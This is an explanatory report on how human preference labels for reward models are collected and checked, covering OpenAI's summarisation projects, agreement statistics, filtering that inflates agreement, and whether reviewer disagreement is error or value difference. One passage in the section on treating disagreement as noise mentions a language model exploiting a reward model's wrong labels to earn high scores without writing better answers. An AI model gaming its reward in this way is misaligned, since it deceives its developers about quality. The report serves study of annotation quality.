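An attention check tells the reviewer to select a particular answer. It shows whether someone is reading but not whether they understand the task. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), eight candidates labelled TikTok comments about immigrants. One failed by missing one of three attention checks. Another passed the checks but barely agreed with the others on which comments were negative. The team excluded both. One missed check is weak evidence of carelessness, but the second case shows why a project also needs items that several reviewers label.

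In the Bangladesh project, two people labelled each comment, and a senior colleague decided if they differed. The team kept both original labels and the final decision, so it could later look for patterns in the disagreements. But if both people made the same mistake, nobody looked at the comment again. *IF-RewardBench* (2026), a test of how well models judge whether an answer follows instructions, reduced this risk by having inspectors check every item on which two annotators disagreed and about a third of those on which they agreed.

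Spot checks can also determine whether a whole batch is redone. For *MultiWorldBench* (2026), a benchmark for video models, auditors checked 20% of each batch, and if more than 10% of those answers were wrong, someone else redid the entire batch. In a batch of 200, an auditor would check 40 answers and reject the batch if more than four were wrong. If 15% of the 200 answers were wrong, the batch would still pass about a quarter of the time. Larger batches would make the decision more reliable, but each rejection would mean redoing more work.

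When reviewers must give a reason for each choice, an auditor can check the reason as well as the choice. Suppose a reviewer prefers answer A, which attributes leap years to the slowing of the Earth's rotation. The choice alone could look like a matter of taste, but the reason "A gives the correct cause" shows that the reviewer made a factual mistake. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a large preference dataset from Nvidia for which reviewers had to give a reason of 10 to 50 words for each choice. They could search the web but could not use language models.

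### OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project

After the copying failure, OpenAI rebuilt its labelling process for a second summarisation project. The new process used most of the controls in the table, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes it step by step.

The researchers did many comparisons themselves, hired a few labelers, and discussed disagreements with them before writing instructions for a larger group. New labelers went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some of these, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept labelers who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

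In the main work, labelers first read the summaries without the original Reddit post and wrote down what each one seemed to mean. This revealed ambiguities they might have missed if they had read the post first. They then compared the summaries and recorded on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better.

About 10–20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, which the researchers used to measure agreement and to show labelers where they had differed from others. The researchers also occasionally did comparisons themselves to see how well each labeler agreed with them. They answered labelers' questions in a chat room, held office hours and sometimes discussed disagreements with individual labelers on video calls. They kept good labelers for the whole project and dismissed the worst performers.

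The team also worried that labelers' standards would shift as they gained experience and new people joined. Most batches therefore included comparisons between the supervised baseline model's summaries and human-written ones. A change in how often labelers preferred the model's summaries would probably have meant that their standards had shifted, but the rate stayed about the same throughout. This check uses averages, so it wouldn't detect two labelers whose standards had shifted in opposite directions.

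Reviewers' standards can change during a project. In an early version of the 2019 experiment, labelers rated text from 1 to 10, and Ziegler and colleagues found that the scores drifted as labelers got used to the changing model's output. Reviewers' standards can also shift together. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored some texts a second time. Their new scores correlated at 0.68 with each other, but only at 0.58 and 0.42 with their own first scores. High agreement late in a project may therefore mean that reviewers have settled on a standard that doesn't match the earlier labels.

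### Removing weaker labels did not help

Stiennon and colleagues also tested whether the reward model improved when they left out the less reliable labels. For each labeler, they calculated the confidence threshold above which they expected labels to match the researchers' choices 80% of the time. Labels below the threshold were less useful for training, but the reward model was still more accurate with them than without them. Leaving out the labelers who agreed least with the researchers didn't help either.

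A labeler who is right 65% of the time still picks the better summary nearly twice as often as the worse one. Removing that person's labels reduces noise but also removes evidence, and in this project the lost evidence seems to have mattered at least as much as the reduced noise. The result shows that disagreement with the researchers isn't a good enough reason to delete a label, but it doesn't show that a project can keep every labeler, because these labelers had passed the training and the team had dismissed the worst of them.

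The researchers did use the confidence thresholds to clean the validation set, on which they compared reward models. Noisy labels in that set can make a good reward model look worse than it is, and removing them doesn't reduce the training data.

### Agreement above chance

People who choose at random will sometimes agree, and how often depends on the number of options. Two random choices would match 25% of the time with the four options of the 2019 experiment, and 50% of the time with the two options of the 2020 project. A chance-corrected rate shows how much of the possible agreement above that level people reached:

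$$\frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The result is 0 if people agree only as often as random choices would, and 1 if they always agree. Two labelers judging the cheerfulness of stories in 2019 agreed 38% of the time, which gives $(0.38-0.25)/0.75$, or 17%. The other figures from the two projects work out as follows:

| Project and task | Who agreed | Agreement | Random choice | Above chance |
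|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, cheerful stories | Two labelers | 38% | 25% | 17% |
| 2019, cheerful stories | A researcher and a labeler | 44% | 25% | 25% |
| 2019, cheerful stories | Two researchers | 62% | 25% | 49% |
| 2019, Reddit summaries | Two labelers | 46% | 25% | 28% |
| 2019, Reddit summaries | A researcher and a labeler | 38% | 25% | 17% |
| 2019, Reddit summaries | Two researchers | 61% | 25% | 48% |
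| 2020, Reddit summaries | Two labelers | 72% | 50% | 44% |
| 2020, Reddit summaries | A researcher and a labeler | 77% | 50% | 54% |
| 2020, Reddit summaries | Two researchers | 73% | 50% | 46% |

The main text of the 2019 paper gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and labelers, but its detailed table lists them as the agreement between pairs of labelers. This report uses the table's version.

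For Reddit summaries, agreement between researchers and labelers rose from 17% above chance in 2019 to 54% in 2020, while agreement between researchers barely changed, from 48% to 46%. Easier comparisons should have raised agreement between researchers too, so most of the improvement probably came from choosing and training the labelers better. The two projects aren't perfectly comparable, because the 2020 figures leave out cases in which someone had no preference, and correcting for chance can't remove every difference between choosing from four options and choosing from two.

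The 2019 labelers agreed with each other on summaries more often than they agreed with the researchers. That would happen if many of them followed a rule that the researchers didn't share, such as preferring copied sentences. Agreement between reviewers shows that they are consistent, but they may all be making the same mistake.

Agreement also depends on which pairs are compared. In 2020, labelers' agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Each of the hardest pairs consisted of two summaries from the same model. Agreement could therefore fall as a model improves and its completions become more alike, even if reviewers are just as careful. Researchers reached about 95% agreement when they discussed the comparisons first, but their answers were then no longer independent.

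### Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Equal chances for every option are a poor baseline when reviewers use one answer much more often than another. Cohen's kappa, a common measure for two reviewers, has the same formula but calculates chance agreement from how often each of them gives each answer:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k a_k b_k,$$

where $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the shares of items to which the first and second reviewer give answer $k$. Suppose each of two reviewers approves 90 of 100 completions, and they agree on 90 of them. They would agree on 82% by chance, because $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. Kappa is therefore $(0.90-0.82)/0.18$, or 0.44. With equal chances as the baseline, the result would have been 0.80.

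Some projects calculate chance agreement differently. *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (2023) calls its measure Cohen's kappa but sets chance agreement at 1 in 25 for a task with 25 possible labels, which treats all the labels as equally likely. Kappa values from different projects therefore may not be directly comparable.

For *IF-RewardBench*, two annotators agreed 92% of the time, but kappa was only 0.67. These figures imply chance agreement of about 76%, so one answer was far more common than the other. Reporting only the 92% would overstate the difficulty of the task or the skill of the reviewers.

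Kappa can also be misleadingly low. For *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of when an assistant should use what it remembers about a person's preferences, two annotators checked 200 pairs of situations. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5%, but chance agreement was also 99.5%, so kappa was 0. With almost no rejections, their labels contain almost no information about whether they would recognise the same bad pairs, so the kappa of 0 doesn't mean that they worked at random. To test whether they would, the researchers would have to add pairs known to be bad.

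Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of reviewers, even when they haven't all labelled the same items. It compares disagreements:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between labels on the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement if the same labels were shuffled among the items. For ratings on a scale, disagreement can be the squared difference between two scores. If that averages 0.6 for ratings of the same completion and 2.0 after shuffling, alpha is $1-0.6/2.0$, or 0.70. As with kappa, 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 perfect agreement. Alpha also drops when one label dominates. For *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), people recorded how research papers described their annotation work. They agreed on 79.2% of entries, but alpha averaged only 0.585.

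A weighted kappa also accounts for the size of each disagreement. With the common quadratic version, a gap of four points on a rating scale counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one. Reviewers who often differ by one point but rarely by more can therefore have a high weighted kappa and a low ordinary one. This makes it risky to compare kappas from projects that used different versions, or to judge them all by one rule of thumb, such as treating 0.6 as "substantial".

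### Why three votes helped less than expected

A majority vote should remove some of the errors that individual labelers make. If each of three labelers has an independent probability $p$ of being right, the majority is right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p).$$

The first term is the probability that all three labelers are right, and the second is the probability that exactly two are. For $p=0.72$, the result is 0.81. In the 2020 project, Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the most common answer from three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to only 77%.

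One explanation is that the labelers made the same errors. If all three wrongly favor longer summaries, for example, voting won't correct the error. Suppose they all make the same mistake on a fifth of the comparisons and are independently right 90% of the time on the rest. Each labeler would be right 72% of the time and the majority only 78%, which is close to the observed result. But these labelers would agree with each other on 86% of comparisons, while the real ones agreed on 72%.

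The researchers' own choices were also an imperfect reference, since researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time. If each researcher independently chooses the better summary with probability $q$, then $q^2+(1-q)^2=0.73$, so $q$ is about 0.84. Even a perfect labeler would therefore match a researcher only 84% of the time. A labeler who matched researchers 72% of the time would be right about 82% of the time, and a majority of three such labelers would be right about 92% of the time. That majority would still match a researcher only 78% of the time, because when the two disagreed, the researcher would often be the one who was wrong.

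| Assumption | Two labelers agree | Majority matches a researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers always right, labelers' errors independent | 60% | 81% |
| Researchers always right, labelers share errors on a fifth of comparisons | 86% | 78% |
| Researchers and labelers both make independent errors | 71% | 78% |
| Observed in 2020 | 72% | 77% |

An imperfect reference explains both observed figures without any shared errors. The match is only suggestive, because the researchers' 73% comes from a different set of comparisons than the vote, and the calculation treats every comparison as equally hard. The calculation also assumes that one summary is always better, although some disagreements may be differences of opinion. Comparing labelers' answers with researchers' answers cannot reveal errors that both groups share, because their answers match in those cases.

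If the third explanation is roughly right, the vote improved the labels by about ten percentage points, twice the measured improvement. A team that looked only at agreement with its own researchers would underestimate how much extra reviewers help. The 2020 team still usually collected only one label per comparison, to cover more comparisons.

One person's answers can be an unreliable reference because that person may answer the same question differently the second time. When annotators for *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) saw some questions twice, they gave the same answer 82% of the time, though this figure is rough because only five questions were repeated. A project can't expect two annotators to agree with each other much more often than each agrees with their own earlier answers.

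### How filtering raises reported agreement

Suppose five reviewers each choose between two completions, and the project keeps only the three answers that agree most. At least three of the five answers will always match, so the project would report perfect agreement even if every reviewer chose by tossing a coin.

Real datasets show a milder version of this effect. For an Nvidia dataset from 2024, three to five people compared each pair of completions on a scale from −3, for a much better first completion, to 3, for a much better second one. There was no option for a tie, though reviewers could mark both completions as invalid. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, report the agreement at each stage as a quadratically weighted kappa:

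| Stage | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Raw preferences | 0.489 |
| After keeping the three closest answers and dropping pairs on which these were more than two points apart | 0.843 |
| After also dropping pairs whose average rounded to zero | 0.878 |

No reviewer changed an answer between these stages. If four people answered −3, −1, 2 and 3, the team kept −1, 2 and 3, then dropped the pair because these answers were still four points apart. The team removed 10% of the pairs this way and 22% of the rest under the rule about averages, about 30% in total. Because the filter selects for agreement, it would have raised kappa even if it didn't make the labels more accurate.

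The filter may still have been useful. An answer far from the others could be a wrong click, and a pair with strong preferences in both directions has no clear winner. But to find out whether filtering helps, a team has to compare a reward model trained on the filtered data with one trained on all the data, as OpenAI did in 2020. The final rule also discards some pairs that a majority vote would keep. If three reviewers answer −1, −1 and 1, two prefer the first completion, but the average rounds to zero.

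Agreement had risen in a similar way for the parent dataset, which contains ratings of single completions. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports a weighted kappa for helpfulness of 0.465 at first, 0.706 after improvements to the process and 0.791 after a final filter. Three people rated each completion, and two more joined if their ratings differed by more than two points. The improvements included clearer instructions and at least two human reviews of each annotation. But the team also removed people who consistently disagreed with the others and kept only the three closest ratings, so some of the first increase came from selection. By the end, the team had excluded about half of all annotations.

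A reward model trained on this dataset scored 88.8% on a standard test, compared with 66.1% for one trained on its predecessor, in which one person rated each completion. The newer dataset also used different prompts, and its completions came from stronger models, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the extra reviewers and filtering.

### Current practice and what projects publish

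Nvidia used nearly the same rules for HelpSteer3-Preference in 2025. Three to five people judged each pair, and the team kept the three answers closest to each other and dropped the pair if these were more than two points apart. The team also dropped a pair if even one person marked both completions as invalid, whereas in 2024 it had removed only that person's answer. A single reviewer can therefore remove a bad pair, or a good one by mistake.

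More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part, and the finished dataset has 40,476 pairs. Reviewers needed a relevant degree for science questions, work experience for code, and fluency for other languages. The weighted kappa of 0.890 applies to the pairs kept after filtering. Wang and colleagues attribute it to strict recruitment, quality control and filtering together, so it doesn't measure how often the original reviewers agreed.

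The strength of preferences in the dataset also varied by vendor. Scale AI's reviewers mostly gave clear preferences, while those from Translated, who judged completions in languages other than English, more often gave slight ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale may have trained its reviewers to judge more decisively, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and produced more similar completions. When training reward models, Nvidia leaves out pairs whose preference ratings average zero, so a vendor's habits can affect how much of its work a developer uses.

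Some projects remove annotators until agreement reaches a target. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026), a dataset about how long people stay in places, collected five answers per task, then repeatedly removed the person with the lowest estimated competence and recalculated alpha until it reached at least 0.6. The final average was 0.68. Since the removals would have continued until alpha reached the target, this average is weak evidence of the original group's consistency. The *Reward Lightning* team instead repeated its training rounds until agreement stopped changing. That rule doesn't guarantee high agreement, so the resulting figure is more informative.

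In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) describe a dataset that tests reward models on text, images, video and audio. Three PhD students wrote the criteria for each comparison and chose the better answer. The team removed 38% of the samples, 23% because the criteria were too vague or too specific and 15% because the students couldn't agree. Only the second group was removed directly for disagreement, although clearer criteria probably make agreement easier too. The team reports an alpha of 0.701 but doesn't state whether it covers all the samples or only those left after the removals.

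Removing unclear cases makes more sense for a test set like this one than for training data, because a comparison without an agreed answer can't show whether a reward model is right. But removing them also makes the test easier than real use, where reward models have to score close and ambiguous answers too.

Rejection rates are harder to find for training data from 2026. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* reports only that experts excluded "a small number" of examples on which they couldn't agree. When the three senior experts later compared trained models' answers independently, their kappa was 0.142. They had four options, including a tie and "both fail", which allowed more disagreement than a choice between two answers. All three still preferred the models trained on the new data to the original one overall. The low kappa suggests that the consensus in the training data depended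 a lot on discussion and revision, and that new experts might not have reached the same verdicts on their own.

A better way to test a filtered dataset is to have people who took no part in the filtering review some of the remaining items. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) reports about 80% agreement in a double-blind check of 5% of its 1,331 pairs of legal answers, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. With only about 67 pairs in the sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 90%. A larger check of this kind would be stronger evidence of quality than a very high kappa from the reviewers whose agreement decided which items stayed.

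Many research papers don't report enough for readers to judge their labels. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to examine descriptions of 2,667 annotation tasks in papers from 2018 to 2025. The papers described how the team recruited annotators for 90.4% of the tasks, but made the guidelines available for only 34.1% and described any training for 18.7%. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), which covers human evaluation of long texts, found quality-control procedures in 22% of papers and data filtering in 6%. About 30% explained how they resolved disagreements, most often by majority vote. Some of these teams may have used controls without reporting them. For preference data, the most useful figures would be agreement before and after filtering, the share of items removed for each reason, and the result of a fresh check of the remaining items.

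## Whether disagreement between reviewers is error

Kappa and alpha count disagreements without regard to their cause. Two reviewers may choose different completions because one misread the prompt, because they want different things from an answer, or because one had no preference but was required to choose. Researchers differ on how common each cause is, and therefore on what a developer should do with the labels.

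### Three positions

Much work on reward models treats disagreement as noise. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) gives the main argument for removing it. During reinforcement learning, the reward model is the only stand-in for human judgement. If it has memorised wrong labels, the language model can learn to exploit them and earn high scores without writing better answers. Some disagreement is clearly error. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) describes safe replies that were labelled "unsafe" because the annotator was judging the whole conversation, not just the reply. Correcting such a label loses nothing, because the annotator wasn't judging what the project had asked about.

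Other researchers think that disagreement often reflects real differences in values or in readings of the prompt. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) is a leading statement of this view. The best argument for it is that careless errors are spread across all reviewers, while differences in values persist, so a majority vote can repeatedly overrule the same people. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings, and more educated people gave lower ones, which random slips wouldn't explain. But raters' traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits. Unmeasured differences in values and noise could both account for much of the rest.

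Reviewers may disagree even when they are experts. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) attributes mental-health experts' disagreements about safety to the different frameworks they use to judge a reply.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, object that both camps assume each label records a preference. They point to a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Survey results also change a lot when "don't know" is an option. If a reviewer had no preference, neither averaging the label with others nor modeling that reviewer's tastes recovers one.

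### What reviewers disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined individual labels from two datasets, MultiPref and Nvidia's HelpSteer2. They counted a pair as contested if annotators disagreed about which completion was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. That covered 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and recorded the likely causes:

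| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One completion refuses, the other complies | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
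| Factual or other errors | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because a pair can have several causes. Most of the disagreements involved style or an unclear prompt, which is evidence against treating them all as mistakes. But the researchers inferred the causes from the completions. If an annotator clicked at random on a pair with one long and one short answer, the result would look like a disagreement about length. The researchers also had trouble agreeing on the causes, with a kappa just under 0.6.

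Ordinary reward models learned little about which pairs were contested. Given one strongly contested pair and one other pair, a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority votes would pick out the contested one 46% of the time on MultiPref and 48% on HelpSteer2, slightly worse than guessing. Training on every individual label didn't help. Zhang and colleagues then trained a model to predict both an average score and how much people's scores would vary. It reached 62% and 58%, and predicted which completion people preferred as well as the ordinary models did. It is still too unreliable to use alone to choose which pairs need a human discussion.

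### Reviewers who contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues reanalysed PluriHarms and PRISM, a dataset of chatbot replies rated by people from many countries, to find out whether labels record settled preferences. They looked for cases where one person had rated two very similar items at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. This happened in 20% of PRISM comparisons and 36% of PluriHarms comparisons. The PRISM figure is 55% in an appendix analysis that includes many more comparisons, so the estimate depends heavily on which comparisons are included.

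The PluriHarms figure also includes differences that were probably justified. It comes from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them the researchers thought one prompt was more harmful than the other. On the other three pairs, which they considered equivalent, 29% of people's ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the same request in different words.

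In the PRISM dataset, one person rated the same polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The ratings of the greeting look arbitrary, but the change on Kanye West could come from a second, more careful reading. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of 44 such contradictions as having no preference behind them. They based this partly on whether they thought anyone could have a preference about the content, and they acknowledge that they couldn't observe the raters' thinking.

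The paper's most striking result uses a different test. Ghafouri and colleagues had three language models sort the PluriHarms prompts into harm themes, such as child harm or privacy. For each person and theme, they then calculated

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within the theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of that person's ratings}}.$$

A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. The paper interprets this as a sign of weak or absent preferences. Most people's average ratios were below 1. The abstract reports that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm judgement for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points.

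Both figures seem to overstate the effect of filtering. The 13.2 points are the difference between the more consistent and the less consistent half of the raters. If the halves are equal in size, removing one moves the overall mean by only half as much, or 6.6 points. For the majority judgements, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt. Using only the consistent half flipped the judgement on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3%, and using only the inconsistent half flipped it on 11. The total is 28, or 18.7%, so the published 18.6% apparently combines two separate comparisons.

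More seriously, this test can't separate carelessness from a thoughtful change of mind, because nobody rates the same prompt twice. It can even penalise careful judgement. Li and colleagues wrote prompts to range from harmless to very harmful. Suppose a person rates five prompts about children's safety 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, matching how dangerous they are. The variance is 800, and if random sets of this person's ratings vary as much, the ratio is 1. Somebody who rates all five prompts 90 gets a ratio of 0 and counts as perfectly consistent. This might also explain why the "consistent" raters saw more harm, since ratings can't vary much when a person puts everything in a serious theme near the top of the scale.

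A better test would repeat the identical item and ask for a reason each time. If the answer changed, the project could ask a third time some weeks later. A person who had changed their mind should usually repeat the second answer, while a careless person's third answer would be hard to predict from either of the first two. Ghafouri and colleagues haven't tested whether filtering by their ratio improves a reward model. It may not, since OpenAI found in 2020 that leaving out less reliable labels didn't help.

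### When several answers are acceptable

Pooling a reviewer's preference with others can lose information, even when that preference is settled. For *Hidden Consensus* (2026), Chua, Lee and colleagues recruited 20 Malaysians to judge answers to 107 prompts based on local online discussions. Each prompt had three model-written answers and three judges. The judges could accept as many answers as they liked and briefly explained each decision.

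On 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two of the three judges accepted more than one of the answers. A method that keeps only the most accepted answer would discard the others. For a prompt about using Malay in a private company, it would keep the practical advice that all three judges accepted and drop an answer that two of them accepted for explaining the tension between the national language and business norms. In an ordinary comparison, a reviewer would have to choose between these answers, and the training data would label one of them "rejected".

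The 79% is weaker evidence than it looks. The judges accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had done so at random, 72% of answers would have won at least two votes out of three and 80% of prompts would have had two or more such answers, which is close to the observed figure. The 79% therefore shows that people often accept several answers when they can, but not that the answers represent different valid viewpoints. The evidence for that comes from the judges' written explanations. The judges may also have accepted some answers together because they were alike, since the models' replies to sensitive prompts sometimes converged on cautious positions.

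Chua and colleagues didn't train a reward model. A reward model trained on every judgement could give two acceptable answers nearly equal scores, so the loss they describe depends on how a developer combines the labels.

### Five reviewers split three to two

Suppose a user writes, "I don't trust the man my sister is going to marry. Should I tell her?" Answer A recommends telling her once, in private, while Answer B recommends saying nothing unless she asks. Three reviewers prefer A and two prefer B.

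| Method | What enters training | What the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A over B | A is better, exactly as if all five had agreed |
| Deletion | Nothing | Nothing from this pair |
| Soft label | A over B with probability 0.6 | A should score slightly higher |
| Separate group models | A different set of labels for each group | Each group's own ranking, if the split follows group lines |

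If the majority vote sets the label, the usual loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores grows, so training on this pair always pushes the scores further apart. Deleting the pair avoids this, but if the project deletes every contested pair, the model's advice on family conflicts will depend on what it learned from other subjects.

A soft label sets the target to 0.6 in the loss that Cohere adopted for Command A. The loss is then lowest when the gap between the two answers' scores is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) builds soft labels in this way from datasets with several annotations per pair. However, a target of 0.6 could mean that five people really disagree or that they can hardly tell the answers apart.

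A soft label also doesn't make the language model give each answer in proportion to its support. As in the derivation of DPO, the best model multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$. If the reference model was equally likely to write A and B, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the trained model will be $e^{0.41/0.1}$, or about 58, times as likely to write A as B. It would keep the 60:40 split only if $\beta$ were 1.

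Separate models work best if, for example, the three reviewers who prefer A are all in one group and the other two are in another. Real groups are rarely so uniform. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and fine-tuned models on the ratings of different groups. Models trained on women's ratings wrote slightly less toxic text than those trained on men's. But alpha for toxicity was only 0.33 to 0.44 within each group they tested, so training a separate model for each group still leaves many disagreements to resolve. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier findings that individual rating habits and moral values predict safety labels better than demographic groups do, although data on them is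 harder to collect.

Ali and colleagues also compared ways of handling disagreement, using seven models and measuring how much each method reduced toxicity:

| Ratings used | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All ratings, kept separately | 0.242 |
| Average | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| One person's rating | 0.146 |
| Only items with full agreement | 0.039 |

Requiring full agreement did worst, but it would also have left very little data. The team had 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 items, and people agreed fully on only about 260 of those items. The amount of data probably doesn't explain everything, because averaging worked much better than a majority vote, even though both give one label per item. The result favours keeping the strength of people's judgements, at least when the aim is to reduce toxicity. It doesn't show that the resulting model represents the people who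 disagreed.

In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) try to remove careless labels without removing real differences of opinion. Their statistical model uses annotators' backgrounds to look for disagreements between groups, and discounts labels that look unreliable. It recovered the right answers better than traditional methods on artificial data, where the researchers knew which labels were noise. On real data, an annotator with an unusual but sincere opinion might still look careless.

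### Choosing a rule for factual and value-laden tasks

In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) recommend treating disagreement according to how subjective the task is. If two reviewers disagree about how often a name appears in a document, at least one has miscounted, but two who disagree about whether a remark is sexist may both have understood the task and done it carefully.

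For a factual task, the project lead should have someone check the answer and correct the label. A three-to-two vote is a poor substitute because, if reviewers are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority in such a split is also right only 80% of the time. A soft label would be worse, because it would permanently give a false answer 40% of the credit. Deletion makes sense only if nobody can establish the answer with reasonable effort.

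For a value-laden task, more detailed rules can raise agreement without making the labels more useful. Kraus and Kroll recount a study of television violence whose rules produced high agreement but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The project lead needs some evidence that the reviewers have settled views before treating a disagreement as a difference in values. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each reviewer's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and offering an "unsure" option. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per person, so each reviewer would need roughly 200 to 400 items.

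If the split persists, someone has to decide how the model should behave, because no way of counting votes can settle that. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* describes three aims: present the range of reasonable answers, adapt to a particular perspective, or match the distribution of views in a population. For the question about the sister, the team could write a third answer that gives the case for speaking up and for staying silent, then check whether reviewers on both sides accept it. For dangerous requests, the team might choose one firm rule and have auditors check labels against it, even if many reviewers would have preferred another.

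An unclear prompt may call for a clarifying question, but automatic evaluation can favor answering instead. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, a model judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to answers that covered several readings of an unclear prompt, and 6.94 to requests for clarification.

Many tasks mix facts and values, and a single overall choice doesn't show which of the two mattered. The project can ask reviewers about errors first and preferences afterwards, much as RedNote does, then correct disagreements about errors and keep each reviewer's preferences.

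## Experiments on rewriting and written comments

A choice between two completions shows which one a reviewer preferred but not why, and it can't produce an answer better than either. Reviewers can also explain their choice in a comment or rewrite the answer to improve it. Both take more time, so they are worth collecting only if they improve the model more than the extra comparisons reviewers could make in that time. Meta had reviewers edit answers for Llama 3 but didn't report how much the edits helped.

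Reviewers might also agree more easily on whether a stated fault is real than on which answer is best, as Ziegler and colleagues suggested in 2019. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, collected labels that come close to testing this. For each of the same 100 items, four people chose between two long answers, highlighted passages they liked or disliked, and ticked reasons on a checklist. Agreement on the choices was moderate (kappa 0.47), but agreement on the exact passages and reasons was negligible.

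The suggestion could still be right, because reviewers didn't have to mark every fault. CH-Wang and colleagues think reviewers would often have accepted each other's highlights, but didn't ask them. A direct test would show each reviewer the others' comments and ask whether the faults are real. The test should include a few invented faults, since some people will agree with almost any criticism.

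### Learning from language feedback

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, tested a way to turn comments into training examples, which they had first tried in an unpublished 2022 report. For summaries of Reddit posts, it works as follows:

1. A version of GPT-3 writes a summary.
2. A reviewer comments on its most important shortcoming, such as a missing point or a factual error.
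3. The model receives the post, the summary and the comment, and writes five revisions.
4. The same model judges how well each revision uses the comment, and the software keeps the one with the highest score.
5. The researchers fine-tune GPT-3 to write that revision from the post alone.

The final training example doesn't include the comment, so the fine-tuned model learns to write the improved summary on its first attempt.

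The researchers derived step 4 from a more general rule. Ideally, the model would write each summary $y$ with a probability proportional to $e^{\lambda R(y)}$, where $R$ is its quality and $\lambda$ sets how strongly to favour good summaries. Nobody can sample from that distribution directly, but training can use the five revisions and weight each one by

$$w_i \propto \frac{e^{\lambda R(y_i)}}{q(y_i)},$$

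where $q(y_i)$ is the probability that steps 1 to 3 produce that revision. The researchers couldn't calculate $q$, so they assumed it was the same for every revision. If two revisions have scores of 0.8 and 0.6, a $\lambda$ of 5 gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and a $\lambda$ of 50 gives nearly all the weight to the better one. They took $\lambda$ to infinity, which leaves only the best revision.

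The method needs a model that can follow a comment. In a simpler test, models had to remove up to three named words from a sentence. GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters got 38.5% of sentences exactly right, compared with 8.2% for the version with 6.7 billion. These results reflect the limits of models at the time, but they explain why the summarisation experiment used only the largest ones.

Reviewers hired through Surge AI commented on 5,000 training summaries. For each post they also compared two other summaries and wrote an ideal one themselves. People then judged the resulting models' summaries of new posts against human-written ones:

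| Source of the summary | Preferred to the human-written summary |
|---|---|
| The model that wrote the first drafts | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on those drafts | 27.3% |
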